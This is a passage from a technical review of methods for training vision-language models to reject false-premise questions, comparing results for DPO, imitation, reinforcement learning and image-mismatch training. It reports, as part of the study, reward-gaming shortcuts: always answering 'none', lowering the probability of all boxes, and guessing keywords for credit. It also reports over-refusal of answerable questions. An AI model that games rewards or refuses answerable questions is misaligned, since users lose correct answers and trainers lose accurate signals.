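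| Question | Accepted answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this image show a kettle with a black handle? | Yes, this image shows a kettle with a black handle. | No, but this image shows a kettle with a red handle. |
| Does this image show a kettle with a red handle? | No, but this image shows a kettle with a black handle. | Yes, this image shows a kettle with a red handle. |

(The formula in the paper's supplement swaps the phrases for the false question, so that the accepted denial would go on to affirm the red handle. The main text describes the version above.)

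For "what" questions, the accepted answer to each version of the question is the rejected answer to the other. DPO then makes "the table" less likely as an answer to the question about the yellow dog because that answer accepts the false premise, even though it is true of the picture.

### Results across models

The table gives the percentage of question pairs that each model answered correctly before and after training:

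| Model | Images | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | CompreCap | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CompreCap | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | CompreCap | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | CompreCap | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |
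| LLaVA-1.6-7B | DOCCI | 10.1 → 26.4 | 12.3 → 29.4 | 8.2 → 24.7 | 13.3 → 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DOCCI | 48.7 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 52.2 | 36.7 → 43.4 | 23.4 → 28.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | DOCCI | 58.1 → 62.6 | 54.3 → 60.1 | 41.8 → 52.7 | 16.8 → 23.7 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | DOCCI | 58.6 → 65.9 | 55.9 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 57.0 | 15.6 → 23.0 |

Every score rose, and scores on relations rose most in the newer models. "What" questions remain hard. On CompreCap, the trained 14-billion-parameter model scores higher than the untrained 38-billion-parameter model on relations (71.2% against 66.8%) but much lower on "what" questions (30.1% against 50.9%). An older model trained on a later version of LRV-Instruction scored between 4.0% and 6.8%, close to chance.

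Some of the gain may come from familiar wording, because one of the five training templates, "Can you see … in this image?", is also used in the benchmark. But the models also improved on HaloQuest, which has questions written by people and lets models answer in free-form text. Scores on its false-premise questions rose from 42.9% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and by 8 to 16 points for the other models.

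### Imitation against DPO

Xiao and colleagues compared the two methods on InternVL-3.5-8B. The first four columns are CompreCap scores, and MMStar is a test of general ability:

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" | *RePOPE* | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| Imitation, false questions only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
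| Imitation, both versions | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, false questions only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, both versions | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

DPO did better than imitation training almost everywhere, and adding the true versions helped DPO most on relations and "what" questions. Imitation training on both versions halved the score on objects.

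The loss function may not be the main reason for the difference between imitation and preference training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for imitation (1 × 10⁻⁴, against 5 × 10⁻⁶ for preference training). The answer format may also have mattered. The imitation data contain full sentences, many beginning with "Yes" or "No", while the benchmark allows three tokens and expects a letter. An answer that began "No, but" would get no credit, even if the model could identify the correct option. This would explain why imitation on both versions lowered the multiple-choice scores but not the score on *RePOPE*, which asks for yes or no. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score on relations rose. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each method and count the answers that contain no letter.

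### Does rejection transfer to other kinds of question?

Xiao and colleagues also trained the model with DPO on one kind of question at a time, always with 160,000 examples in total:

| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" | *RePOPE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 |
| Objects | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 | 93.5 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 91.5 |
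| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 92.9 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 |

They conclude that the training fosters "a more general rejection pattern" that transfers to other kinds of questions. The table supports a weaker claim, because scores on the kinds not trained on rose in only nine of twelve cases. The average gain across all twelve was 1.9 points, compared with 11.8 points on the kind trained on. Training on attributes or relations lowered the score on objects. Scores for the same model differ by up to two points between the paper's tables, so some smaller changes may be noise.

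What looks like a general rejection pattern could also be just a greater readiness to say no. A model can't score well on pairs by always saying no, but one that says yes too often can still gain by shifting towards "no", and most of InternVL-3.5-14B's errors were wrong yes answers. A model with a d′ of 2 that answers 98% of the true questions and 50% of the false ones correctly would get 49% of the pairs right, if its errors are independent and it picks the right correction whenever it says no. Removing its bias without changing d′ would raise this to 71%, with 84% correct on each version. InternVL-3.5-14B's gain on relations was about the same size, from 47.0% to 71.2%.

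Other tests suggest that any such shift toward answering no did little harm to accuracy. On HaloQuest's visually difficult but answerable questions, no model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. On POPE, InternVL-3.5-8B fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on the random version and rose from 85.0% to 86.6% on the adversarial one. Both versions use the same questions about present objects, so the model probably answered yes to fewer of those. With the corrected labels of *RePOPE*, however, its score on the random version rose from 95.4% to 95.9%, so some of the yes answers it no longer gave were probably wrong. The published FINER results combine scores for the true and false versions of its questions, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from a shift.

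A model can refuse more often without perceiving images any better. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Instructing the models to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without mentioning the image, raised refusals by 18 to 41 percentage points. Imitation and preference training also raised refusals, but some of the resulting replies both refused and attempted an answer.

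### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of copying written ones. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The risk for negative questions is that denial may be the easiest way to get a high score.

In this example, a model must draw a box around a described object, or answer "none" if the object isn't in the image. Suppose a model that uses the image is right on 70% of requests when the object is present and 60% when it is absent, and wrongly answers "none" to 15% of requests when the object is present. The table compares its average reward with that of a model that always answers "none". The penalty for wrongly answering "none" is −1.

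| Share of false requests | Looks, reward 1 or 0 | Always "none", reward 1 or 0 | Looks, with penalty | Always "none", with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, always denying earns more once about 64% of the requests are false. The penalty raises this threshold to about 80%. If every request is false, no such penalty can help.

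Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, trained and tested models on 20,000 questions, each with a false premise about an object, attribute or relation. In reinforcement learning, an answer earned +1 if a language model judged it consistent with the reference answer, and −1 otherwise. On the test questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted the premise 83.6% of the time before training, 52.3% after imitation and 29.8% after reinforcement learning. A model that denied every premise would score 0%, so these figures can't show whether the models learned to tell true premises from false ones. Qwen2-VL-7B's general benchmark scores barely changed, which makes constant denial unlikely for that model. InstructBLIP lost up to three quarters of its score on some benchmarks and at one point produced long, repetitive text.

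### When the model never says "none"

The opposite problem arises if the model never denies anything to begin with. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates a group of answers to one question, and answer j with reward r_j gets the advantage

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers mark an object that isn't there, they all get zero reward, so none has a positive advantage and the model learns nothing from the question.

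Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in segmentation in *ViSurf*. Reinforcement learning raised their model's mask overlap from 33.4% to 42.8%, but its accuracy on absent objects fell from 1.8% to 0.0%. To address this, they add the correct answer to the group of sampled answers. If eight sampled answers all get a reward of 0 and the correct answer gets 1, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.8 and each of the others has −0.35.

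Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, instead force the model to generate "There are none" if no answer in the group does. Their method, RC-GRPO, also uses the −1 penalty and halves the weight of false requests. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 true and 1,000 false requests for a box. The last two columns show overall accuracy on their test, where three quarters of the requests are true, and what it would be with equal numbers:

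| Training | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Overall, 3:1 | Overall, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39.5% |
| Imitation | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65.4% |

Imitation led to severe over-refusal even when the data had equal numbers of true and false requests. The false requests all have the same short answer, which is easier to learn than the different coordinates each true request requires. The imitation-trained model's refusals also didn't carry over to gRefCOCO, another set of requests, where it rejected only 12.8% of the false ones. RC-GRPO rejected between 62% and 72%.

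The ranking depends on the mix of true and false requests, although Yang and colleagues call a higher overall score "strictly superior". With equal numbers of each, GRPO and DPO score higher than RC-GRPO. Without the reduced weight for false requests, the first stage of RC-GRPO reaches 60.9% and 74.5%, almost the same as DPO. Much of its advantage over DPO therefore comes from favouring true requests.

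When they used the model's own wrong boxes as the rejected answers in DPO, positive accuracy fell to 0.6%. They suspect the model lowered the probability of all boxes, which would reduce the DPO loss without teaching the model where the objects are.

### Rewards that a bare denial can't earn

A reward can also depend on whether the model identifies what is false. In a second stage, RC-GRPO gives 0.2 for a correct refusal, another 0.5 for naming the false detail and 0.3 for naming the true one. This raised negative accuracy from 59.5% to 61.1% without lowering positive accuracy. But the reward program only checks whether the words appear in the explanation, so a model could earn credit by guessing "behind" when the request contains "in front of", as SESAME did with left and right.

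*ViCrit* (2025) uses a stricter task. The model reads a caption of about 200 words with one false phrase inserted anywhere in it, and gets the reward only if it finds that exact phrase, so answering just "no" is not enough.

Even a strict reward depends only on the answer, not on how the model reached it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning without showing them the images. When tested with images, models with 3 billion parameters still improved about half as much as they did with normal training, and those with 7 billion improved nearly four fifths as much.

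## Whether the model learns to check the image or only to say no

Reinforcement learning without images still improved models' scores on visual tasks, so better answers after training don't prove that a model relies more on the image. The same doubt applies to training on negative instructions. A model that answers "There is no dog" after such training may have checked the image, or it may have learned that the answer to such questions is usually no.

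Reflexive denial has two observable signs. Accuracy rises on questions about absent objects while it falls on questions about present ones, or the model gives the same denials when the image changes and the question doesn't. Lower accuracy on present objects can also come from caution, because a model that needs more evidence before it says yes will miss some objects even though its answers still depend on the image. But if the model regularly gives the same denial for an image with a dog and an image without one, its answers don't depend on the dog.

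### Measurements that reveal it

| Measurement | Sign of reflexive denial | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative accuracy | Negative accuracy rises and positive accuracy falls | Habits tied to wordings that the test doesn't include |
| Yes ratio | Far below the share of questions whose answer is yes | Wrong denials and wrong agreements that cancel out |
| False abstention | The model declines questions that the image answers | Wrong answers that are a plain "no" |
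| Same question, images with and without the object | The same denial for both images | Reactions to traces of editing |
| Same question, black or unrelated image | The answer stays as it was with the proper image | Little about absent objects, since "no" is correct for a black image |

The result is clearest when each question is paired with two images, one for which its assumption is true and one for which it is false. If positive accuracy is P and negative accuracy is N, the model is right about both images for at least P + N − 1 of the questions. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and can't be right both times, so its P + N is at most 1. A model could answer 80% of the 1,000 questions about chairs, microwaves and giraffes without images, but if the questions were paired this way, it would get at most 50% right.

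Guo, Fayyaz and Peng used such pairs of photographs, with an object edited out of one version. By this rule, their model was right about both versions for at least 33% of the questions, and for at least 72% after it was instructed to verify the object. The model lost seven points on present objects, but its answers matched the pictures much more often than before, which suggests that it had not simply become more inclined to say no.

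### How strongly did mPLUG-Owl lean towards yes?

To tell whether training overcorrected a model, one has to know its bias beforehand. For mPLUG-Owl, the published figures seem to disagree completely. If half of a test's correct answers are yes, accuracy A and F1 determine the yes ratio:

yes ratio = (½ F1 − A + ½) / (1 − F1).

On the random version of POPE, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 52% and an F1 of 68% for the original model, which implies that it almost always answered yes. Hu and colleagues, who developed DFTG, report an accuracy of 62.63% and an F1 of 48.37% for the same model on the same version, which implies that it answered yes to only 22% of the questions. Hu and colleagues' results for the model tuned on LRV-Instruction imply that it answered yes to 50% of the questions, which would mean that training on negative instructions made the model answer yes more often.

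Hu and colleagues probably computed F1 with "no" as the positive class, since that interpretation fits POPE's design. If so, the original model answered yes to 78% of the questions.

| Figures | Test | Yes ratio, original | Yes ratio, tuned on LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | POPE, random | about 100% | about 60% |
| Hu and colleagues, F1 for yes | POPE, random | 22% | 50% |
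| Hu and colleagues, F1 for no | POPE, random | 78% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | MME | 54% | 46% |

Both groups probably found that the model leaned towards yes on POPE, but how strongly is uncertain. Different prompts, or different ways of sorting free-form replies into yes and no, may explain the difference between 78% and nearly 100%. On MME, the same model hardly leaned either way.

The results also support different conclusions about what the training did. On MME, both accuracies rose, and d′, which measures how well a model tells true from false, went from 0.43 to 1.27. In Hu and colleagues' results on random POPE, accuracy on absent objects rose from 35% to 69%, but accuracy on present objects fell from 90% to 68%, and d′ rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. On the popular and adversarial versions, d′ rose by about 0.2. The MME results suggest that LRV-Instruction taught mPLUG-Owl to distinguish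 true from false instructions, while Hu and colleagues' POPE results suggest that it mostly taught the model to say no. Neither group reports enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

### Language models that lean towards no

Vision-language models answer with a language model, and recent language models tend to lean the other way when they work with text alone. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two forms. One form required a yes or no, and the other offered two statements to choose from, such as "Restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country" and its opposite. For each form, they calculated

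Δ = negative accuracy − positive accuracy.

On a balanced test, the yes ratio is (1 − Δ)/2, so a positive Δ means the model says no more often than yes. Their bias score is half the difference between Δ for the yes/no form and Δ for the form where the model picks a statement. It is positive if the model denies more often when it has to write "no" than when it can pick a statement with the same meaning.

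Song and colleagues sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong, or lacked the knowledge. The bias was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Giving the models a text with the relevant facts reduced the bias, while step-by-step reasoning increased it in most cases.

Many of these denials seem to mean "I don't know". Song and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B that option. When the correct answer was yes and the model lacked the knowledge to answer, it changed 94% of its "no" answers to "I don't know" but only 30% of its "yes" answers. However, it also changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer.

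In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate lean towards answering no in 12 open models on 6,600 yes/no questions about arithmetic, short stories, properties of things and everyday situations. The lean was generally smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

A vision-language model that can't tell whether there is a dog under the bench also lacks the knowledge to answer. If its language model already tends to say no when it lacks knowledge, a modest number of negative examples might be enough to bring out that tendency. This is a conjecture, since neither study used images. The yes-bias of the 2023 models also shows that visual instruction tuning can override the language model's original tendency.

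### Training with the wrong picture

Ahmed and colleagues come closest to training a model that can't use a question's wording to decide when to say no. Their method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), first trains the connector to pick the correct image for a question from five candidates. It then trains the language model on four images per question, to answer when given the correct image and decline when given a blank one or either of two wrong ones.

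Fifteen training runs on ten models used the same recipe. Before training, 45.0% to 88.2% of the replies to blank and wrong images were answers that the image didn't support. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a caption of the image that the model had actually received. It flagged 96% of the answers that humans had labeled unsupported, but only 60% of the answers it flagged had that label, so the true rates are probably lower.

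For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were:

| Image | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Proper | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained model declines far more often when the image is wrong than when it is right, which a habit of saying no can't explain. But the check seems coarse. In one run, among wrong images from the same domain, the model gave unsupported answers to 1.8% of the third least similar to the proper image and 37.5% of the third most similar. Many of the close matches are chest X-rays, and the trend is weaker within each domain. The model may mostly have learned to check whether a picture is of roughly the right kind. Consistent with this, wrong images drawn at random trained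 it just as well as same-domain ones.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on image quality. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the proper images, a version trained only with the second stage declined to answer 74.8% of the questions, up from 22.2%. A model that relied only on the wording of the questions would have declined equally often with and without the blur. Declining is reasonable if the blur hides the answer, but the model could also have learned to decline whenever a picture looks unusual.

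The drawback is false abstention, which varies widely between runs of the same recipe. The worst case came from another model, InternVL3-8B. Its second run had the lowest rate of unsupported answers of all 15 runs, at 2.9% compared with 13.5% in its first run. But false abstention was 44.3%, compared with 6.2% in the first run, and accuracy on proper images was 35.9%, compared with 49.6%.

Training on wrong images causes most of the refusals of answerable questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never declined an answerable question when trained on only proper and blank images. It declined 2.8% when trained on proper images and wrong ones from another domain, 10.8% when the wrong images came from the same domain, and 26.4% with both kinds of wrong image. A blank image is easy to recognise, but to detect a wrong photograph the model has to set a threshold for how well it matches the question, and some proper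 images fall below that threshold.

### What LRV-Instruction taught Qwen2.5-VL

Ahmed and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, half of them negative, with the settings of their second stage. They then tested it on their own questions with proper, blank and wrong images:

| Training data | Unsupported, blank | Unsupported, same domain | Unsupported, other domain | Unsupported, all | False abstention |
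|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Proper images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Proper images, some questions unanswerable | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 73.9% | 1.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |

After training on LRV-Instruction, the model's rate of unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 73.9%. It declined only 1.4% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 49.0% to 54.0%, so it had not learned to say no by reflex. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that learning to reject false questions about valid images doesn't teach a model to decline valid questions about invalid images.

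A question paired with the wrong image can also have a false premise, as when someone asks which white structures form an X in an X-ray image that doesn't show them. Ahmed and colleagues checked their 3,000 same-domain training pairs and found only two in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about. A model that had learned to check premises in general should therefore have declined most of the questions with wrong images. This model seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps to reject the kinds of false detail that GPT-4 writes about photographs.

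Practice in giving short answers could account for all of the rise from 44.7%, so the rise doesn't mean that the negative instructions did harm. The rate rose further after training on proper images alone, and the negative examples may even have held it down. The proper-image data came from different sources, so a better test would be to train on the positive half of LRV-Instruction alone.

The evidence is also limited to a single training run on a model that Liu and colleagues never used. The test consists largely of medical images, documents and video frames, while most of LRV-Instruction's images are photographs. Ahmed and colleagues didn't ask the model about absent objects in ordinary photographs, so their result doesn't show whether LRV-Instruction worked for its intended purpose.

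The model in the third row, trained to decline unanswerable questions about proper images, learned something similarly narrow. Ahmed and colleagues wrote those questions from 36 templates. With blank and wrong images, the model declined about 60% of questions about documents and text in photographs, which resemble the templates, and at most 5% of the others. They conclude that the refusal depended on the text of the question, but wording alone can't explain the results. About 150 of the 500 questions with proper images were also about documents or text. A model that followed the wording would have declined around 90 of these, but this one declined only two of the 500. It used the image to decide whether to decline, but only for the kind of question it was trained on.

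Training on wrong images transferred well to new domains. With one of the ten domains left out of training, the rate of unsupported answers in that domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training included all ten. On MMStar, the general test that also appears in the *FINER* results, the two-stage version cut unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2% without lowering accuracy. But on HallusionBench, where the questions match their images, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. Learning to decline questions paired with the wrong image doesn't seem to help with misleading questions about the right one.

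### Answers learned from the wording

Qi and Wang document habits of this kind in Qwen3-VL-8B. Exactly half of their training pairs had the answer yes and half had no, but for some question forms one answer was much more common. Of 2,400 pairs with negated questions, only 146 were about absent objects. The object was present in the rest, so the right answer to a question like "Is there no toaster?" was nearly always no. Training on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy on negated questions about absent objects by about 22 points.

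To find out why, they compared the model's log odds for the correct answer with the real image and with a black one. The value with the black image measures the wording's contribution, and the difference between the two values measures the image's contribution. On negations about absent objects, the image's contribution rose by 3.9, but the wording's contribution fell by 10.3. Training had strengthened both the model's use of the image and its reliance on wording, and the reliance on wording had the larger effect.

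The model trained without filtering out wrong labels did much worse. It got only 4.0% of these negations right, close to the 6.7% that a text-only classifier got. But its F1 on *RePOPE* stayed at 93.2% after training. *RePOPE* only includes questions about whether an object is present, never whether it is absent, so it couldn't detect the problem. The other four benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development didn't detect it either.

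Counting questions had a simpler giveaway, which was whether they were singular or plural. The generator wrote "Is there exactly one toilet?" in the singular and "Are there exactly six toilets?" in the plural. Answering yes to every singular question and no to every plural one solves 91.3% of the ordinary counting pairs. A model could therefore say no to the plural questions without checking the image and usually be right.

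Training can also create a habit of saying yes. Qi and Wang's repair questions use "above" and "below" but never "under". When they tested the trained model on photographs of one object under another, it wrongly agreed that the object was *on* the other in 70.3% of cases, up from 11.7%. With "above" in place of "on", it never agreed. Given a choice of captions, it picked the correct one for every photograph. The model evidently had the visual information, but whether its answer reflected it depended on the preposition in the question.

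### Remedies and their evidence

Matched positives have the most direct support. In Liu and colleagues' ratio experiment and the *FINER* experiments, models trained by imitation on negatives alone did badly on yes/no questions, and adding positives fixed this.

Qi and Wang's results show that positives and negatives have to match closely, because balance within one form of question doesn't protect accuracy on a closely related form. In their randomly drawn training pairs, 23.4% of the negations were about the existence of an absent object, and the model's accuracy on that form didn't fall. But only eight of the 2,400 were about the position of an absent object, such as "Is there no toaster to the left of the knife?" when there is no toaster. On that form, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 16.0%. Each figure is based on only 25 test pairs, but a drop from 18 correct to four is hard to attribute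 to chance.

TIDE's results show that pairing the same question with different images can work, provided that developers watch false abstention in every run.

The evidence that varied wording helps is indirect. Qi and Wang trained a model on template questions and then reworded the test questions. On failures involving spatial relations, the model's accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 76.8%. They didn't test whether training on reworded questions would prevent this drop.

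They did test corrective answers, which state the fact after the yes or no, as in "No, there is one truck, not six." The accuracies below are approximate and calculated from the published scores on *RePOPE*:

| Training answers | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 94% | 94% | 44.1% |
| Bare yes or no | 96% | 83% | 51.7% |
| Corrective | 92% | 96% | 42.0% |
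| Corrective, double weight on yes/no | 93% | 94% | 43.6% |
| The same, without general instructions | 96% | 62% | 65.2% |

Training on bare answers made the model say yes too often, even though half of those answers were no. Training on corrective answers barely changed its yes ratio. In these longer answers, the yes or no receives only 9.2% of the weight in the loss. Doubling that token's weight raised its share to 16.9% and recovered 2.3 of the 3.5 points that corrective answers had lost on questions the model had previously got wrong. However, corrective answers made the model more sensitive to the questions' wording. When Qi and Wang reworded the questions, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 8.4 points after training on corrective answers, but by only 1.8 after training on bare ones.

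The last row suggests that general instructions are another safeguard. They normally made up half of each training batch, and two thirds of them used the original model's own reply as the target. Without general instructions, the model wrongly said that more than a third of the absent objects were present.

Calibration corrects a model's bias toward yes or no after training. Bhatt and Ivanova take about 100 questions, half with the answer yes, and calculate the model's average log probability for "yes" and for "no". They then subtract these averages from the model's log probabilities on each new question. Suppose the log odds of yes average 3 when the object is present and 1 when it is absent, so the model usually says yes in both cases. Subtracting the overall average of 2 turns these into 1 and −1. If the model ignores the image, the log odds have the same average whether or not the object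 is present. Subtraction then reduces the average to zero in both cases, so calibration can't help.

In their most extreme example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to 91% of a balanced set of questions about short stories. Calibration raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. But a correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10.4% of transfers to another model or prompt, and in 21.9% of transfers to another dataset. Developers would therefore have to recalibrate for each model and prompt, using images and questions like those of the intended users. The nearest equivalent for images is Ahmed and colleagues' adjustment to the first token of a refusal, which reduced false abstention but led to somewhat more unsupported answers.

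A separate check before the model answers is an alternative to training. Ahmed and colleagues compared several on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Unsupported answers | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE, one run | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| SigLIP, an image-text matching model, screens the image | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Instruction to decline when the image doesn't fit | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first judges whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% |

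On both measures, screening with SigLIP did as well as training. But the trained model correctly answered more of the questions with proper images (45.4% against 38.4%), because screening can only discard answers, not improve them. Asking the model to judge the image first almost eliminated unsupported answers, but it also made the model decline most of the questions it should have answered.
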